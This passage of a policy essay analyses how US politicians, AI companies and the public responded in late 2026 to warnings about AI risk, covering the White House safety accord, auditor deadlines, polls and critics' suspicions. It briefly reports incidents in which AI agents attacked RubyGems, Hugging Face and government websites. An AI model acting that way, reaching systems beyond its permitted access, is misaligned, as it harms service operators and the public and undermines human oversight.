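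On 14 September, President Trump called the danger from AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Yet fifteen days later he sat at the White House with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI while they signed a safety accord.

The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. It mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei called it "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

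The accord set no dates. A government task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, and on 3 December it agreed on deadlines with the companies. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that all these commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

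None of the bills in the table had become law by early December. California and some other states already had binding rules for the most advanced models, but had passed them before Coxon's post. The Federal Trade Commission was developing an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face some legal risk.

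An earlier wave of alarm had produced a firmer response. In October 2023, after the first open letters, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and because Congress had not put the requirement into law, it lasted about 15 months.

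### Other explanations

The timing suggests that public alarm mattered, but several other influences were at work in the same weeks.

- **Briefings.** The Washington Post wrote on 16 September about the years of briefings on Capitol Hill that came before the sudden interest. Lieu, Hawley and Blumenthal could name a bill within days because they had already written one. But those bills had been waiting for support for months. The briefings therefore explain what members proposed better than they explain why so many spoke up in the same week.
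- **Incidents.** Hawley and Blumenthal's letter cited "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and systems. Three days after Coxon's post, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service for sharing software, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that week that it had stopped several scientists' efforts that could have led to biological weapons.
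- **The election.** Many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control Congress. Senator Chris Murphy wanted his party to campaign against the AI industry's political money. The election gave them a reason to talk about AI, but it also left almost no time to pass anything.
- **The companies' interests.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly already setting up a body to regulate themselves. An accord based on self-policing suited them, and it suited a president who opposed new rules.

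The effect of the incidents is the hardest to separate from the effect of the alarm. The July attack on Hugging Face apparently caused no comparable rush in Congress, but that may be because members spend most of August away from Washington. The attacks also made Coxon's warning easier to believe. Without them, its 110 million views might have led only to a week of jokes about doomsday.

Public alarm best explains why Trump held a signing ceremony to address a danger he had just called a hoax. It explains less about the terms the companies signed, which were largely what they and Trump preferred. That outcome is closer to Culpepper's quiet politics than the public outcry in September would suggest.

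The effect of public alarm may also come later. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January. Some members want a committee devoted to AI, which Lieu had privately proposed to his party's leaders. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so a strict AI law would still need his consent or many Republican votes.

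### Polls before and after

Opinion polls show surprisingly little sign that the warnings raised concern. Majorities of both parties told YouGov in May that AI was moving too fast, and majorities of both still said so in the AP-NORC poll, about two weeks after Coxon's post. The two pollsters offered different answer choices, so their figures can't show whether concern rose or fell in between. YouGov described concerns as rising quickly in its September poll, but most Americans had been uneasy about the speed of AI for months before they heard of Coxon.

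Pew Research Center, which has asked a similar question for longer, found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, then stayed at about half for the next two years. The rise followed both the release of ChatGPT and the first open letters, so nobody can say how much the letters contributed. Despite this lasting concern, Congress passed no law on extinction risk.

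The public's priorities are harder to judge, because people could call everything on the poll's list important. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many adults wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers as wanted it to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Fewer than half thought competing with China was that important, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. That ranking is awkward for Trump and Johnson, who gave China as a main reason not to act.

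AP-NORC's October question about people's votes is a better guide, and AI came far behind the economy in it. There is no August result for the same question, so it can't show whether AI had become more important to voters since then. Smith and her co-authors write that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. In late November, Wiblin thought opinion was already shifting quickly and expected further AI incidents to raise the issue's importance suddenly.

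A pollster could test this properly by asking the same people about their priorities every month and comparing their answers before and after the next big warning.

### Suspicions of marketing

Many people didn't believe the warnings were sincere. Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and some commentators saw Hubinger's post as what Axios called "fear marketing". In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain.

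Critics suggested several motives for the companies' warnings. The warnings might work as advertising, since an AI that could kill everyone must also be good enough to run a business. Talk of extinction might distract people from present harms. Or the companies might want rules that only they could afford to follow. Wimbish and Dayen suspect that OpenAI and Anthropic, which were spending enormous sums, wanted a slowdown so they could spend less. They argue that if the government let the largest companies agree on the pace of development, the result could be a cartel.

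The blogger Scott Alexander answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) by pointing out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Coxon and the former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo risked large sums of money when they left and spoke out.

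Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried long before he had a company. In October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, Amodei discussed the risk with Yudkowsky and others, and a 62-page record of the discussion exists. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said he hoped competing AI developers could cooperate on safety.

This is good evidence that Amodei means what he says, but weaker evidence about his proposed remedy, because someone can sincerely fear extinction and still prefer the solution that suits his own company. Alexander's argument refutes the claim that AI safety is a trick to sell shares, but a regulator would still need to watch for the cartel that Wimbish and Dayen describe.

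Alexander also argues that such a plot would be very stupid. Later events partly support this, since by late October Anthropic had annoyed officials in both parties and attracted the attention of the Federal Trade Commission.

The suspicion still hurts people who have no connection to the companies. A voter who hears the same warning from Anthropic and from a small charity may dismiss both. Voters are more likely to dismiss groups whose donors own shares in Anthropic, however honestly those groups present the evidence.

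### Complaints from officials

Six weeks after Coxon's post, lawmakers and White House advisers told Axios that AI leaders had become a political liability. Curi (2026) reported in *Washington's message to AI execs* that even officials who favoured AI wished its founders would stop talking and build their products safely. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, had written to Amodei complaining about his "panic-inducing commentary". Curi herself wrote that talk of catastrophe was turning an already complicated debate into "an impossible moral panic".

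These complaints support the fear that alarming messages can make policymakers less willing to listen. A senior House Democrat also told Solender that people who brought him extreme predictions usually damaged their own credibility. But he still thought Congress needed to understand AI better and supported a special committee on it, so the warnings had not put him off the subject.

Many of the complaints also had little to do with alarm:

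- Several lawmakers objected that AI executives promised prosperity and predicted doom, sometimes in the same appearance.
- Administration officials were angry that Amodei had attended the gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. Anthropic told the government on 8 October and published the news the following evening. It said it had briefed officials once its reviews were complete.
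- Representative Ro Khanna objected to the idea that people should accept some harm in return for AI's benefits, and said nobody could trust billionaires to keep the public safe.

The officials who accused Anthropic of "hiding the ball" wanted it to tell them more, and sooner. An independent scientist who describes the danger consistently and has no financial stake would avoid most of these complaints, though probably not Moreno's.

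### Hasty and symbolic rules

Wimbish and Dayen call mass panic the "most hostile setting for sound public policy" and would rather the government used existing laws. One precedent for their worry is Britain's 1991 ban on particular dog breeds, which Parliament rushed through after several savage attacks. In 2018, a parliamentary committee concluded that the law was failing to protect the public, partly because other breeds also attack people.

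Congress passed none of the proposals in September 2026, but two of them, the Frontier Act and the Senate draft, would override state laws. If public alarm had pushed Congress to rush through a weak version of either, AI companies could have ended up with fewer binding rules than before. The Democratic senator Maria Cantwell opposed overriding state laws for this reason, unless the federal standard was strong enough.

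In October, Anthropic proposed a safety bill that would override state laws, a step the company had generally opposed. The bill defined a catastrophic incident as one causing at least 50 deaths. That figure provoked a backlash, although state laws also define catastrophes by the number of deaths, and one of Anthropic's senior policy staff soon retreated from parts of the bill. A threshold like this takes time to explain, and a frightened or suspicious public may conclude that smaller death tolls don't matter.

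The more obvious result was symbolic. On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order directing the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The new name doesn't make any model safer, and it makes warnings harder to follow because campaigners have long used "superintelligence" to mean something far more powerful than today's chatbots. Voters who read that the government already uses Super Intelligence on its websites may not understand what campaigners want to ban.

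The accord could be more than symbolic, because an auditor with full access to a company's models might discover a serious problem that the board would find hard to ignore. In the commitments published in December, the companies also promised controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But each company hires its own auditor, and the published deadlines don't require the company to release the findings. Trump's adviser David Sacks has already praised the companies for accepting responsibility. If voters believe him, legislators will have less reason to replace the promises with a law.
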